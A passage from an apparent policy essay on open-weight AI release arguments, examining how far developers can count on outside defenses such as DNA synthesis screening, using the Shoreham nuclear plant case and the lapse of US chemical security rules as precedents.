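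*Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), a paper for a conference of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, observes that analysts normally settle whether a safeguard is effective and independent during the analysis, but often don't consider whether it can be audited until someone has to audit it. It is too late for a developer to find out after release whether it can check a defense.

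Strict rules can also be too harsh. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that many real safeguards partly depend on one another. Treating them as independent may be too optimistic, but giving them no credit ignores the protection they provide. Similarly, DNA screening surely stops some people, so setting its contribution at zero is wrong, though it errs on the side of safety.

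These tests don't cover whether anyone has to keep the safeguard running. At a chemical plant this question rarely comes up, because the owner controls the safeguards and can order staff to maintain them. When several companies build parts of one system, engineers can use safety-case contracts. Each company writes its own module of the safety case, and the contract matches every assumption in one module to a guarantee in another. Suppose the maker of a train's brakes assumes that power will never fail for more than a tenth of a second. If the power company guarantees only that outages will last no more than half a second, the safety case has a gap, even if the power has never failed.

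A release argument written this way might assume that suppliers will stop at least 72% of dangerous orders until 2031. No supplier has guaranteed this. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's protocol commits its members to following a procedure but doesn't commit them to catching any particular share of dangerous orders.

Component suppliers also pass conditions to their customers. A maker of railway signalling equipment may not know where a railway will install it, so it lists the conditions, such as inspection intervals, under which its safety case applies. The car industry standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part on stated assumptions about the vehicle, which the carmaker must then check. Meta's advice that businesses add guardrails to Muse Glimmer resembles such a condition. It can work for a business that wants a safe product, but the suppliers and moderators who would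 have to stop a malicious user are not party to it.

### The county that refused to plan

American regulators once had to decide whether a company could count on help that a government had refused to promise. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had built a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required an adequate emergency plan for the area around each new plant and expected state and local governments to help write it.

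Anyone leaving Long Island by road has to pass through New York City. In February 1983, after years of cooperating with LILCO, the county legislature voted 15–1 that residents could not safely evacuate. It stopped all planning, arguing that a plan would mislead people into thinking they were protected. Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any plan from the company.

LILCO wrote its own plan and formed an emergency organization from its employees and contractors. It also argued that state and county officials would respond to a real accident whatever they said beforehand, by carrying out the plan or deputizing company staff. According to a filing in Nuclear Regulatory Commission records, LILCO based this "realism" argument on a December 1983 press release in which Cuomo discussed a possible accident at the plant.

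A licensing board rejected the plan in August 1985 because of the county's refusal. The commission reversed that decision the following July and told the board to assume that, in an emergency, the county would act responsibly and use LILCO's plan. The county remained free to refuse. Environmental Law Reporter's *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk* (1987) records an appeals court's ruling that the county's resolutions broke no federal law because the county "simply has refused to cooperate".

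In October 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the realism argument into its regulations. It would assume that in a real emergency officials "will exercise their best efforts to protect the health and safety of the public" (NRC, 1988). A licensing board could also presume that officials would generally follow the company's plan, unless the governments rebutted that presumption, for example by offering an adequate plan of their own.

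To benefit, the company had to show that the governments' refusal was the main reason it couldn't meet the usual 16 planning standards. It also had to give the governments copies of its plan and make a sustained, good-faith effort to win their participation. It still had to convince the commission that the plan would adequately protect the public.

LILCO had tested its plan on 13 February 1986. The county had made it a crime to play the parts of county officials in such an exercise without its approval, but a federal court struck down that law three days before the test, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) watched the exercise but gave no overall verdict. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness*, a report by Congress's auditors, explains that FEMA believed it couldn't judge the area's preparedness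 unless the governments took part or LILCO had legal authority to carry out the whole plan.

In *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing board found that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws, which barred a full license until LILCO corrected them. Most of the flaws concerned communications. LILCO's organization gave the public confusing and conflicting information and gave reporters some that was wrong. In one test, drivers had to warn residents by loudspeaker after sirens failed. They took between 70 and 90 minutes, and by then the slowest group had covered only about half its area.

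In September 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the new rule, in a decision that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) forwarded to the judges hearing the Shoreham appeals. The court thought it "hardly unreasonable" to predict that governments would follow the only plan available once an accident had happened. Later that month a licensing board settled the remaining disputes in LILCO's favor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988), the board dismissed the dispute over best efforts to penalize the governments for disobeying its orders to disclose evidence, so the ruling is weak evidence of how well officials would have performed.

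The commission voted 4–0 in April 1989 to let Shoreham run at full power. Shoreham was the first American plant licensed on the basis of a company's own emergency plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. By then LILCO had agreed to sell the $5.5 billion plant to the state for $1 in return for a decade of rate increases. LILCO's shareholders approved the deal in June. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Decommissioning Plan and Authorizing Decommissioning of Facility* (1992) authorized the state's power authority to dismantle the plant.

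The new rule may have hastened the closure. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that the state's efforts to close Shoreham sped up after the commission dropped its requirement for government participation. LILCO won the right to count on officials who had refused to help it, but never put the plant into commercial operation.

### What Shoreham supports on each side

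The case is encouraging for defenders of open release. An expert regulator and a federal court both accepted that a company may count on help that nobody has promised, and even on help that someone has publicly refused. They reasoned, sensibly, that local officials who opposed the plant would still try to save their own residents, and that few people would choose to improvise rather than follow the only plan available.

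But this reasoning depends on the officials' public duty, and LILCO ran into trouble when it needed private companies. Its plan relied on a local radio station, WALK, to broadcast warnings. WALK withdrew, LILCO named a Connecticut station instead, and that station's participation also became doubtful. LILCO then turned to the state's emergency broadcast network, led by a station in New York City. The governments argued that the presumption of best efforts didn't cover private broadcasters, who had no obligation to carry the warnings. The licensing board ruled for LILCO on the broadcasting issue, but the withdrawals had already shown how easily a private company can leave. DNA suppliers and online platforms are private companies too, so they are more like WALK than Suffolk County.

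Best efforts can also be inadequate. Opponents of the rule said it assumed that governments had the resources to carry out a company's plan, but the appeals court replied that it made no such assumption. The presumption covered what officials would try to do, not whether they could succeed. In the 1986 exercise, LILCO's own staff made serious mistakes even though they wanted the plan to work.

People also need to know about an emergency before they can respond to it. LILCO would have told officials on Long Island about a reactor accident, but a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders can't tell a dangerous one from any other, so even decent staff would have no reason to make their best effort.

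The emergency plan was also a backup to the reactor's own safety systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that its rules allowed a plant to run for four months with defects in emergency planning before the commission had to decide what to do about them, but a serious defect in the emergency cooling system would have justified shutting the reactor down immediately. After an open-weight release, the developer can't shut the model down, and it has no equivalent of the cooling system unless it has removed the dangerous knowledge from the model.

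Shoreham is therefore a fairly good precedent for treating an unpromised defense as a backup, provided the developer has asked for help, shared its plans and tested the result, but it is a poor precedent for making such a defense the main reason a release is safe.

### Four defenses and five tests

The table applies the engineers' tests to four outside defenses and also shows whether anyone is obliged to provide each one. A defense is specific if it addresses the harm in question, and independent if neither the model nor the failure of another defense weakens it.

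| Test | DNA screening | Controls on materials | Moderation | Software patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Yes for whole genes; weaker for short sequences | Yes for listed pathogens and chemicals; weaker for new ones | Yes for public posts; no for private abuse or extortion | Yes for reported flaws; no for flaws nobody has found |
| Independent | Partly: AI design tools may make sequences harder to recognize | Mostly: a license check doesn't depend on what a model knows, though insiders can pass it | Partly: models can produce more than people can review | No: models that find flaws also add to maintainers' backlog |
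| Dependable | Unproven: no published catch rate for suppliers | Varies with enforcement | Varies by platform; no reliable removal rate | High for browsers that update automatically; low for neglected devices |
| Auditable | Yes, with test orders, but researchers keep most results private | Inspectors can check laboratories; a developer usually can't | Partly: complaints reveal some failures but not a rate | Partly: anyone can count released fixes, but installed ones are harder to count |
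| Obliged | By October 2027 for federally funded American buyers; mostly voluntary elsewhere | Yes for listed materials; many contract laboratories set their own rules | Yes in the United States for intimate images after a valid request; less for other content | Vendors often promise support for a set period; volunteers owe nothing |

Controls on listed pathogens come closest to passing the tests. They are legally binding, and a better chatbot doesn't help an unlicensed person pass a background check. But they cover only some routes to a weapon, so they wouldn't be enough on their own even if they passed. Automatic browser updates also do well, although a capable model creates more work for the people who write them.

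DNA screening, the safeguard that release arguments about biology need most, does poorly on obligation and dependability. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, and notes that the industry has no formal oversight of how well suppliers screen the rest. The estimate predates NSTM-6, the American policy of November 2026. It also leaves out dangerous orders that a supplier screens but fails to catch, so the share of dangerous orders that get through could be higher than 20%, even for a buyer who picks a supplier at random.

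Moderation deserves some credit against disinformation and almost none against extortion.

### Turning a hope into a commitment

A developer that wants to rely on a defense can help fix most of the weak entries in the table. A law helps most because it covers suppliers that would never volunteer. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists published an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening by law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. They wanted the same rules for every manufacturer and records that would let investigators trace an order, and they urged Congress to act in its current session.

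Many suppliers want this too. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, wrote in The Scientist that he had signed an open letter with the same demands. He also wants audits and real penalties, since a rule without them would be more voluntary guidance. But signing a letter takes a developer little effort, and the bills before Congress had not passed by mid-November. Until one does, a developer can cite the letter as evidence of its intentions but not as a defense.

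A contract is quicker. According to Hovde and colleagues, about four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a significant share of the bulk market for synthetic DNA. A developer could pay them to screen every customer to an agreed standard, accept unannounced test orders and give a year's notice before cutting back. This would turn an assumption about good suppliers into something close to an engineer's guarantee, but a malicious buyer could still go to a company that hadn't signed.

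Money helps most where the people who maintain a safeguard are willing but overworked. OpenAI's subsidized access to its cybersecurity tools gives maintainers another way to find flaws, but a salary would give them time to fix those flaws. A grant that pays a maintainer for several years in return for an agreed response time is much closer to a commitment than subsidized tools are. But people may still be using the weights when the grant runs out.

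Developers can also share tests. Before publishing a model that designs proteins, a developer could give the makers of screening software a large set of the model's outputs so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Microsoft's researchers did something similar before publishing their 2025 paper in *Science*. In return, suppliers could let an independent reviewer see how they performed on test orders. The reviewer could tell the developer whether its assumption held without revealing which suppliers had failed.

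Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio watermarks AI-designed proteins by choosing certain amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, according to a hidden pattern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* explains that a supplier with the right key could check for the watermark and compare it with what the customer had said about the order. The method is a proof of concept and reportedly leaves the protein's function intact. A watermark from a design tool with good safeguards of its own gives the supplier some assurance that the sequence is probably safe.

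SynthID Bio could save suppliers time by letting them focus on unmarked sequences. It helps much less with open-weight design tools, because users can leave the watermark out, as they can with image models, and can also remove the safeguards that give it its meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledges that a watermark doesn't by itself prevent deliberate misuse. Suppliers would also have to decide to check for the watermark, and they haven't promised the developer that they will.

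### Making release conditional on a test

The strongest commitment a developer can make alone is to withhold the weights until a defense reaches a measured standard. The developer can set that standard by working out how badly the defense could perform before the release became unacceptable.

Suppose a developer expects its model to lead to two capable attempts per decade and will accept at most one success in that time. DNA screening then has to stop at least half of the attempts. The developer publicly commits to that figure and asks an independent group to place 20 test orders with randomly chosen suppliers. If at most 5 get through, the developer can be fairly confident that screening meets the standard for a buyer who orders once, because a result this good would occur only about 2% of the time if the true pass-through rate were 50%.

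A buyer who can try three times without consequences is harder to stop. To keep that buyer's chance of success below 50%, suppliers could let through at most about 21% of single orders (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5). Five failures in 20 is 25%, so the same result would now count against release. The developer has to choose which kind of buyer to worry about before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose the one who is easier to stop. No random test can show that the safeguard would stop a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen.

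An outside reviewer should set the standard or at least approve it, since the developer wants to publish and chose the estimate of two attempts. The reviewer could also require a repeat test shortly before release, because suppliers may have changed their practices since the last one. After release, the condition can no longer affect the published model, although the developer can apply it again to the next one.

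Supporters of conditional release should admit that rivals may publish first, and that waiting for a law could leave researchers and small companies without a useful model for years. As with the defenders' head start, waiting is easiest to justify for a model that would be the first of its kind.

### Whether lobbying is an admission

Critics can use the June 2026 letter against the companies whose leaders signed it, by arguing that the signatories would have no reason to ask Congress for more if DNA screening were already good enough. The signatories also warned of "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. That warning is hard to reconcile with any claim by a developer who signed that later barriers make its model safe.

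People lobby for laws that require what they already do well. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and their customers, and nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. A supplier with excellent screening might still want a law to settle that question or to stop competitors from undercutting it.

Some policymakers suspect that established companies want rules that new competitors can't afford. Hovde and colleagues find this unpersuasive because free screening software exists and the largest suppliers compete fiercely. Two of the three work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory screening, but their point about free software is sound. AI companies have a different incentive, because a rule for DNA suppliers puts most of the cost on another industry and might also make limits on AI models seem less necessary.

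These motives make the letter weak evidence about how well the best suppliers screen. It is much better evidence about whether every manufacturer screens, because the signatories asked for rules that would cover all of them. Their mixed motives don't undermine that point, since a universal mandate would be unnecessary if every manufacturer already screened.

OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models, and Altman and Hassabis both signed. OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss never relied on DNA screening, so Altman's signature doesn't contradict it. But if either company later cites screening as a reason to publish a more dangerous model, it will have to explain what has improved since June 2026.

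## What happens to the argument when a defense weakens

A defense that a developer relied on can weaken after the weights are published, even if the developer checked its assumptions carefully. Erosion, a lasting fall in how much an outside defense stops, has at least five causes, some much easier to foresee than others.

| Cause | Instance | How an outsider could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law lapses | Congress let the American chemical-security program expire in July 2023 | The law contains the expiry date |
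| A government drops a policy before its replacement is ready | The White House ordered new DNA-screening rules in May 2025 and took 18 months to issue them | Official announcements |
| A holder changes its business | The radio station WALK withdrew from the Shoreham emergency plan | Only if the holder tells someone |
| Technology goes around the defense | Researchers found new ways to assemble genomes from strands too short for gene-length screening | Scientific publications |
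| AI weakens the defense | AI tools altered proteins so that some screening software missed them | Tests of the defense against current models |

A defense can weaken for several reasons at once. While American suppliers were waiting for new screening rules, Monrad and colleagues were tracking advances in genome assembly and AI agents that made existing screening less adequate.

### The lapse of American chemical security rules

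Until July 2023, American facilities that held large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals had to protect them under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The Department of Homeland Security started the program in 2007, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), CISA had classed about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. CISA was supposed to inspect them every two years and could order them to correct problems. It also checked workers, and visitors who would be near the chemicals unescorted, against the government's terrorist watchlist.

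Congress had to renew the program every few years and had always done so. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). But Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill on 26 July, shortly before the Senate's recess, and the program expired two days later. Security experts expected Congress to restore it that autumn, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*, but Congress still hadn't done so by September 2026.

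Meta published the weights of Llama 2 ten days before the program expired. Llama 2 was probably too weak for the lapse to matter, but a developer publishing a much more capable model that week would have had good reason to expect a renewal.

After CFATS expired, facilities no longer had to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. In HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, CISA estimated that it would have found over 200 security gaps in the first four months, because it had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding gaps at more than a third of them. CISA also estimated that at least 180 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection, and that about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without a watchlist check. These figures are mostly projections from earlier rates, and CISA wanted the program back.

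Companies could still protect their sites voluntarily. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, adopted a security code for its members in 2002, five years before CFATS. When it surveyed members in January 2024, one company said it was still conducting background checks. In the same survey, reported in the council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, 96% wanted CFATS back and 85% worried that a continued lapse would hinder security. But CFATS had also applied to businesses in farming, plastics and pharmaceuticals, as Quartz reported, and many of those may not follow the council's code.

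CISA continued to offer free advice and site assessments through ChemLock, a voluntary program. But nobody could replace the watchlist checks, because only the government has the list.

The voluntary help later shrank as well. Between September 2024 and September 2025, CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52. GAO found that CISA had stopped most on-site assessments and that companies no longer knew whom to call with a security question. GAO recommended that CISA offer facilities voluntary checks of their workers against the watchlist. The old checks had cost CISA about $500,000 a year. In August 2026 the department rejected the recommendation, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns.

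The department plans to rebuild CISA, which had lost nearly a third of its workforce. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that the department wants to recruit roughly 600 people over about a year, once the Senate confirms a new director. Recruits will take time to learn what the former inspectors knew about individual plants.

It is hard to say how much protection the lapse removed. Paul argued that the program duplicated other agencies' work and favored big companies that could afford compliance officers. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) also quotes him asking how security had worked before the government got involved, and answering that companies had to insure their plants. An insurer has reason to demand good fences around an expensive plant, but less reason to worry about the theft of a small amount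 of a chemical, which might cost the owner little even if it killed people elsewhere.

The watchlist checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The checks cost $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. A match isn't a foiled attack, but the checks may also have discouraged people from applying for jobs at these plants, and the match count doesn't include those people.

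CISA hasn't assessed how the lapse affected security. It stopped receiving inspection data when the program ended, and GAO found that the older data was no longer reliable enough to use. The lapse therefore removed both the program's protection and much of the evidence about how well facilities were protected. A developer relying on chemical controls would know that its argument had become weaker but couldn't tell by how much.

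### When the released model weakens the defense

Congress would presumably have let the chemical rules lapse whether or not anyone had published an AI model. When AI weakens a defense, however, the release itself can contribute. A developer may publish a model because DNA screening stops most dangerous orders. If the model then helps people design sequences that screening misses, the premise that justified the release may no longer be true.

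A model can weaken a defense just by creating more work than moderators or maintainers can handle. Casper and colleagues also note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, so the version that defeats a defense may be one that the original model's developer never tested.

The cost of ignoring this can be large. Suppose that a release raises the number of capable attempts from 10 to 15 a year, and that DNA screening has a pass-through rate of 28%. Expected successes rise from 2.8 to 4.2 a year, an increase of 1.4. But if the model also raises the pass-through rate to 40%, expected successes rise to 6, an increase of 3.2. With N₀ and q₀ for attempts and the pass-through rate before release, and N₁ and q₁ for the same quantities afterward:

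added successes = (N₁ − N₀) × q₀ + N₁ × (q₁ − q₀)

The new attempts account for 1.4 of the added successes (5 × 0.28) and the weaker screening for 1.8 (15 × 0.12). A developer that measures screening before release and assumes it will stay the same leaves out the 1.8. Most of those successes come from the 10 attempts that people would have made anyway, which now succeed more often.

The developer should test the defense against people who already have the model. Sharing the model's designs with the makers of screening software would test the defense against the model as published, but not against later versions. A company that plans to publish a stronger model every few months should at least test the defense against the ones it is already developing.

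AI can also strengthen defenses. In the study that the Institute for Progress cited, an AI-assisted customer check cost about a twelfth as much as a human one, and an open-weight model might let a small supplier run such checks without sending confidential orders to another company. A release could therefore lower the pass-through rate. But suppliers have to adopt the tools to get this benefit, while an attacker only has to download the model. A developer that expects its release to improve a defense should be able to name the suppliers or maintainers who have agreed to use it.

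The safeguards inside the weights can weaken in the same way. Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes some engineering skill today, but newer AI agents may be able to do much of that work for people who lack the skill.

### What closed and open developers can do

Suppose a change in the law raises the pass-through rate of DNA screening from 28% to 50%, and 10 capable attempts a year depend on one company's model. The expected number of successes then rises by 2.2 a year until someone fixes the problem. If the model is closed and the company blocks the relevant requests within a month, the expected total is about 0.2 extra successes. If the model is open and screening takes 18 months to recover, as long as the White House took to replace its DNA-screening policy, the total is 3.3.

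The closed developer can also limit biology questions to verified customers, withdraw the model, or search its past records for people who may have exploited the weakness before anyone noticed it. These measures can fail, and a company may be reluctant to lose revenue by restricting or withdrawing its model. These measures also do little if attackers can switch to an equally capable open-weight model.

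An open-weight developer still has several things it can do, but few of them affect copies that people already have.

| Action | What it can achieve | Effect on existing copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold later releases | Keeps stronger models from making the problem worse | None |
| Warn the holder | May lead to a faster repair | None on the copies; less harm from them if the holder acts |
| Pay for repairs | Helps a holder that is willing but short of money or staff | None on the copies; less harm from them once the repair works |
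| Ask hosts to delist the model | Makes new downloads harder | None; people can continue to run and share what they have |

Paying for repairs is the most useful of these because it can restore the defense against every copy, including copies of other companies' models. But a company can't pay for every repair. After the chemical program lapsed, an AI company could have paid for fences and cameras at chemical plants, but it could not have bought access to the terrorist watchlist.

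Delisting a model works best very soon after release. Later, it mostly stops people who hadn't yet thought of downloading the model, and someone planning an attack can often get a copy elsewhere. The developer may not know how many copies exist, because the spread of open-weight models is hard to track, as Casper and colleagues point out.

### Indicators and triggers

A developer might promise to monitor the outside defenses it relies on and update its safety case as they change. In a living safety case, which the operator keeps revising while the system is in use, the operator does this with indicators and triggers. An indicator is a measurement tied to one of the safety case's assumptions. A trigger is a preset value at which the operator has to act.

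For a release argument that relies on DNA screening, one indicator could be the share of test orders that suppliers ship. The developer might pay an independent group to place test orders every three months and set the trigger at 25% of orders shipped. Another could be how many altered sequences designed by researchers with the newest AI models get past the suppliers' software. Some indicators are almost free to track. The chemical rules, for example, had an expiry date that anyone relying on them could have noted in advance. The developer should arrange its own measurements where it can, since government data may stop when a program ends.

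With a closed model, a trigger can lead to an action that makes the safety case valid again. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, for example, promises to correct any problem within a month. An open-weight developer can run the same tests and learn just as quickly that suppliers are shipping half of the test orders. The claim in its safety case that the risk would stay below a certain level is now false. The developer can revise the document to admit this, but the risk stays the same because the developer cannot restrict the model.

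Triggers still help an open-weight developer decide whether to publish the next model. They could also help with a model it has already published if someone else has agreed to act on them. For example, a developer might put money in a trust that would fund emergency repairs once the indicator reaches 25%, and suppliers might agree in return to review every order by hand until the repairs are finished. The developer would have to arrange this before publishing, because afterward it has less reason to pay and the suppliers can no longer ask it to delay the release.

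### Planning for a weaker defense

An open-weight developer can do little after release, so it has to allow for erosion beforehand. One way is to assume that the defense will always be as weak as it could plausibly become while people might use the model. In the earlier example, a pass-through rate that rose from 28% to 50% over five years led to 19.5 expected successes. A developer that assumed 50% throughout would plan for 25, which leaves some margin if the defense erodes sooner than expected.

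It is hard to decide what is plausible. In July 2023, the House vote and the experts' predictions might have led a developer to dismiss the idea that Congress would abandon chemical security for years. A safer rule is to count a law as a defense only until it expires. A later president could also withdraw NSTM-6, the American policy on DNA screening, so a cautious developer would assume that suppliers might go back to screening only voluntarily.

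A developer could require two defenses that don't share a cause of failure. If each lets through 20% of attempts and they work independently, 4% get past both. But if one fails completely, the rate rises to 20%, five times as high. So the release has to be acceptable with either defense missing, at least for as long as a repair would take.

Defenses that can back each other up are also hard to find. Controls on live pathogens don't back up DNA screening, because they guard a different route to a weapon. A backup has to stop people on the same route, and it should depend on different staff and funding. CISA ran both the mandatory chemical program and its apparent backup, ChemLock, and the agency's staff cuts in 2025 weakened the help that remained. The cuts also weakened defenses against a very different harm, because they led CISA to reduce its support for organizations dealing with cyberattacks.

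The strictest approach is to release only models that would be acceptable without the outside defense. The developer then doesn't have to predict how suppliers or legislators will behave. OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss and Meta's for Muse Glimmer come close to this in biology, although both relied on comparisons with other open models. However, a developer following this rule would have to withhold some stronger models that would have caused little harm in practice. If screening lets 28% of attempts through, a developer that ignores screening can accept only 28% as many added attempts as one that counts on it.

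Assuming that the defense will fail completely seems justified when the possible harm is a pandemic, because nobody can undo the release or the deaths. That assumption would be too cautious for most software flaws in a browser that updates automatically, where the maker has a strong record and can usually fix a failure quickly. For harms of that kind, it is more reasonable to assume that the defense will be weak but still work.

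### Whether newer models make the old one irrelevant

Defenders of release can reply that five years is far too long to worry about, because open-weight models improve so quickly that an attacker in 2028 is unlikely to choose one from 2026. If a better open-weight model comes out within months, the older one adds very little risk after that, and its developer doesn't need to account for a defense that weakens years later.

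This is a good argument about the effect of a single model. Attackers will usually prefer better tools, and recalling the old model would achieve little if they could download a better one. But some older models will remain attractive because they run on cheap equipment or because their developers filtered the training data less carefully than later developers did. The argument also depends on other companies continuing to publish stronger models after the defense has weakened. If they responsibly stopped, the last model published would remain the best available and would stay useful to attackers for much longer.

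The larger problem is that every developer can make the same argument. Özcan and colleagues raised the possibility that one company might publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The cautious company could then cite that model as its baseline and publish too. Rival models released during OpenAI's review of gpt-oss helped OpenAI's case in this way, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer to publish.

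Suppose ten successive releases each raise the number of capable attempts by 10%. Each developer can correctly say that its own model adds little, but together the releases raise attempts from 10 a year to about 26 (10 × 1.1¹⁰). If the share of attempts that gets past DNA screening rises from 28% to 50% over the same period, expected successes rise from 2.8 a year to 13. No developer had to defend an increase of that size, and none was responsible for checking whether screening still worked.

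Developers could avoid this by measuring every release against the same fixed date, so that the increases in risk are added together. They would need to agree on the date and on who keeps the total, and a company that refused to take part could still publish. Meta's policy of ignoring other general-purpose AI when it decides which dangers are new has a similar effect within one company. A developer acting alone can also ask whether the risk would be acceptable if every company with a comparable model released its weights. This test will sometimes count against a model that would have added almost no risk by itself, but it makes the developer consider the total risk before releasing the weights.
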